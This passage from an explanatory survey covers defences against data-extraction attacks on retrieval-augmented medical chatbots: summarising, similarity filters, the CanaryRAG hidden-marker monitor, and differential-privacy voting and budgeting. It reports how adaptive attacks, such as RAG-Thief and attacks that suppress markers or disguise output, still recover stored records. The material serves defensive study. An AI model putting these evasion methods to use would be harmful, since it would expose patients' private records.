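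Summarising cut the medical leaks by about half but made almost no difference to leaks of personal identifiers. A summary written for a particular query keeps the text relevant to that query. If the query resembles the words that usually come before a phone number, the number is the relevant part of the email, so the summary keeps it and drops the greeting and small talk. Similarly, a patient's account of a disease is relevant to a question about that disease.

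The evidence on identifiers is thin, because the retriever returned only 134 distinct emails in this test. Zeng and colleagues' figures show no more leaked identifiers with summarising than without it, although they write that summarising increased the number.

Summarising also made the medical answers much worse. Their ROUGE-L score against the doctors' real replies fell from 0.39 to 0.13, barely above the 0.10 the model scored without retrieval. Rewording, which ROUGE-L penalises, can't explain the drop, because the version that kept the original wording scored no better. The summariser may have discarded too much, or found nothing relevant in many of the dialogues.

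In their benchmark, Qi and colleagues used a simpler method and instructed the main model itself to summarise. For queries made of random tokens, this cut the copying score from 100% to 4% on the Vietnamese medical records and from 61% to 36% on the Chinese ones. The score measures shared wording, so a summary that reveals a patient's diagnosis in new words counts as a success for the defence. Zhang and colleagues found that a summariser reduced leaks but also made answers less faithful to the retrieved text.

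Adaptive attacks can still recover much of a store when the chatbot uses summaries. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, ran two such attacks on a store of 500 medical chunks, allowing up to 1,500 attempts. Summarising reduced the share of chunks recovered from 97.4% to 76.0% for the attack from Di Maio and colleagues, and from 73.4% to 65.4% for RAG-Thief. It helped more against RAG-Thief on an encyclopedia store, where the share fell from 49.6% to 10.4%. Across their tests, a chatbot with summarising used on average almost five times as much computation as an unprotected one.

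Qi and colleagues also tested two methods that reword private text. VAGUE-GATE rewords only the sensitive details in the retrieved records and gave moderate protection. SAGE rewrites the whole store in advance and reduced leakage more than VAGUE-GATE, summarising or protective instructions did. The team compared these methods only on the Harry Potter and Pokémon stores, because rewriting a larger one would take too long. They estimate that SAGE would need more than ten days for each of two larger stores, and would cost $217 for 112,000 medical dialogues and $6,097 for the Enron emails. They consider this impractical, though a clinic might find $217 acceptable.

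### Checking the answer

A filter can compare the answer with the retrieved records and block it if the two are too similar. The simplest kind looks for exact copies, such as runs of 20 matching tokens. A paraphrase has no such runs, so this filter would miss the reworded answer in the earlier example about a painful knee.

Personal identifiers need a separate filter because they are often much shorter than 20 tokens. Software can recognise the format of a phone number or an email address, but a patient's name or an unusual life story has no fixed format. A filter that blocks every phone number would also stop the chatbot from giving out the clinic's own number.

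Zhang and colleagues added a filter that blocked answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the retrieved text. This filter would catch the knee example, which scores 0.77. Together, the filter and the query classifier reduced what the disguised requests leaked to between 3% and 30% of the maximum.

Some of the remaining leakage may come from how the filter measures overlap. Suppose the system retrieves four records of equal length, and the answer is an exact copy of one. If the filter compares the answer with all four at once, the score is 0.4 and the answer passes. Comparing the answer with each record separately would give a score of 1 for the copied one.

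A filter that compares meanings would catch more paraphrases, but it would also block good answers. As Xie and colleagues point out, a proper answer has much the same meaning as the record it draws on, so similarity in meaning can't show whether an answer only uses the record or discloses it.

### Hidden markers

Xie and colleagues avoid this problem with a system called CanaryRAG, which inserts random strings into the retrieved records before the model receives them. An ordinary answer would not normally contain these strings. If one appears while the model is writing, the system stops the answer before that part reaches the user. The name comes from a similar method in software security, where a program places known values in memory and checks whether an attack has changed them.

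An attacker who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs each query a second time in parallel, with an added request to output the markers, and hides this second answer from the user. For an ordinary query, the second answer contains the markers. If too many are missing, the query has probably interfered with them, and the system raises an alarm. The table shows the share of attacks on a medical chatbot that the system detected.

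| Type of attack | Markers only | With the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to the defence | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Adapted to suppress the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Adapted to disguise the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The attack from Di Maio and colleagues recovered only 1.6% of the same store of 500 medical chunks, even though the researchers let the attacker continue after each alarm. Answer quality hardly changed. The second run nearly doubled the computation but added little delay, because both runs happen at the same time.

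The system raised false alarms for 0.13% of ordinary medical queries, and for 0.08% and 0.15% of those to two other stores. Even these low rates matter if attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 genuine questions and ten attacks a day. At 0.13%, the system would raise about 13 false alarms and ten correct ones, so an operator who blocked every flagged user would block more patients than attackers.

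Xie and colleagues aim to stop attackers from reconstructing a whole store and don't promise to protect any single record. About one in twenty adapted attacks still escaped detection, and one successful query is enough to expose a patient. They also left out attacks that use ordinary questions, because these reproduce the stored text less faithfully. The tests therefore don't show how well the markers would work when a model copies a few sentences from a dialogue without being asked to.

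### Differential privacy

Filters and classifiers have to recognise a suspicious query or answer. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can influence the answer, whatever the query. The formal definition compares two stores, D and D′, that differ by one record. A chatbot A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) is in S] + δ

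The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely an answer can become when the record is in the store. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ is a small extra allowance, and e is about 2.72.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an answer that has a 1% chance without a patient's dialogue can have at most a 2.7% chance with it. With ε = 10, a common setting in research on RAG, the answer can be up to about 22,000 times as likely with the dialogue as without it. This sets no limit on an answer that already had a 1% chance, such as a common diagnosis.

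The same setting still offers some protection for text that is hard to guess. Suppose that, without the dialogue in the store, the chatbot would produce the patient's ten-digit phone number only by a random guess, with a chance of one in ten billion. With ε = 10 and δ = 0, adding the dialogue can raise that chance to at most about one in 450,000. If δ is 0.0001, as in two published systems, the limit is about one in 10,000 per answer.

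### Answering by a noisy vote

A system can limit what the model says by choosing the words of its answer by vote. Zhiyuan Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, reviews five systems, including DPSparseVoteRAG by Koga and colleagues. DPSparseVoteRAG randomly divides the retrieved records into groups and runs the language model once on each group. Each run votes for the next word of the answer, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before choosing the winning word. Each record belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

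Suppose 50 retrieved dialogues form ten groups, and a visitor asks how to treat a mild cold. If eight groups vote for "rest", removing one patient's dialogue changes the count by at most one, and the noise hides the difference. If the visitor instead asks for a phone number that appears in only one dialogue, the phone number gets at most one vote and will probably lose.

This method protects the patient, but it also makes any fact that appears in only one record hard to retrieve. It therefore suits questions that many records can answer together. A doctor couldn't rely on it to find out which drug a particular patient received last year.

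Each vote uses up some of the privacy budget, so a long answer uses more than a short one. DPSparseVoteRAG saves budget by first checking, also with noise, whether the groups' choice matches the word the model would write without any records. It holds a private vote only when the two differ.

The systems in Zhang's review report budgets of similar size, but these cover different things.

| System | Reported ε | What the budget covers |
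|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | 2 to 40 | One answer |
| DP-RAG | About 5 | One answer |
| DP-KSA | 1 to 8 | One answer |
| MURAG | 10 | All answers |
| DP-SynRAG | 10 | A synthetic store, for any number of queries |

DPSparseVoteRAG usually needed a privacy budget (ε) of at least 10 per answer to do better than the same model without retrieval. DP-KSA, which privately selects keywords and writes the answer from those alone, did so from an ε of about 2. DP-SynRAG uses its privacy budget once, to create a synthetic text store. Later queries use no more of it, but the chatbot can't use any detail that the synthetic text doesn't preserve.

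### How queries use up the budget

If each answer reveals a little about a record, many answers can reveal a lot. For T answers with a budget of ε each, the basic guarantee for all of them together is

total ε ≤ T × ε

If each of 100 answers has ε = 10, the total is 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection. More careful accounting hardly lowers this total when ε per answer is so large.

*Private-RAG* (Ruihan Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MURAG, a method that gives each record its own privacy budget (ε). A query uses some of a record's budget only if the record's similarity to the query passes a threshold, and the system stops using the record when its budget runs out. In the main experiments, each record could serve only one query. MURAG answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and in most cases did better than the same model without retrieval. Answering each question separately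 with a private method required a total ε above 1,000 to do comparably well.

The team also tested MURAG on 100 patients' questions, with about 200,000 medical dialogues in the store and Mistral-7B as the language model. At ε = 10, MURAG again did better than Mistral-7B alone. An attack designed to detect whether a given dialogue was in the store did no better than chance, but it did little better than chance even without protection. Zhang cautions that the privacy guarantee doesn't explain this result, since ε = 10 would in theory allow an almost perfect attack.

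MURAG works best when questions have little in common. If someone repeats a query, answers after the first may be poor because the most relevant records have used up their budgets. Zhang calculates that a record relevant to 1% of random queries has an even chance of dropping out after about 70 queries. For a record relevant to 25%, it takes fewer than three. In a collection of medical dialogues, those about common complaints would probably drop out first.

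Wu and colleagues saw the effect with chains of related questions. Only 17.6% of the documents that MURAG retrieved were among the 50 most relevant to the question, compared with 72% to 79% for unrelated questions. A second version, which privately chooses a new threshold for each query, raised the share to 40.7%. The researchers suggest the system could also reuse its earlier answers as source material, which would use no more of the privacy budget because those answers are already private.

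### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees protect individual records, but one patient may have several. According to Zhang, if a patient has 20 records and each has an ε of 10, the general bound for the patient is an ε of 200, which is a much weaker guarantee. Experiments with the HealthCareMagic dialogues treat each conversation as a separate record and don't establish how many belong to the same person.

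The guarantee also fails if the chatbot shows its sources, because displaying a private record reveals both its contents and the fact that it is in the store. An operator who wants differential privacy therefore can't let users open the original records behind an answer. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only the text of the answer. Response times, for example, could still reveal something about the retrieved records.

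### Combining defences

Some defences make up for each other's weaknesses. A query classifier stops requests that openly ask for copies, including those that pass a similarity threshold because they mention a relevant disease. A threshold removes unrelated records that a disguised request might otherwise expose. MURAG depends on such a threshold, because without one every query would use up some of every record's budget.

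Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection, but they tested the main defences one at a time and leave coordinating them to future work. Adding more filters may not help if they all miss the same queries. An ordinary question about a disease can pass both a classifier and a threshold, and a summary will keep the details the question asks about. Permissions would stop that question from retrieving another patient's dialogue, but only if the chatbot doesn't need to share records between patients. For a shared store, differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a guarantee that holds however a query is worded.

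Many of the favourable results come from attacks that were not designed to get around the defence. Zeng and colleagues tested summarising with the queries they had used on the unprotected chatbot, and Zhenting Qi and colleagues reused their earlier copying request. The disguised requests that Zhang and colleagues tested show how misleading such results can be. Xie and colleagues did adapt their attacks to the markers, but they also designed the defence, so another team might find ways around it that they missed.

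Bodea and colleagues found that few papers state exactly which kind of leakage they protect against. Before relying on a published result, an operator would need to check whether it covers copied text, paraphrases or both, and how many queries the attacker could send.
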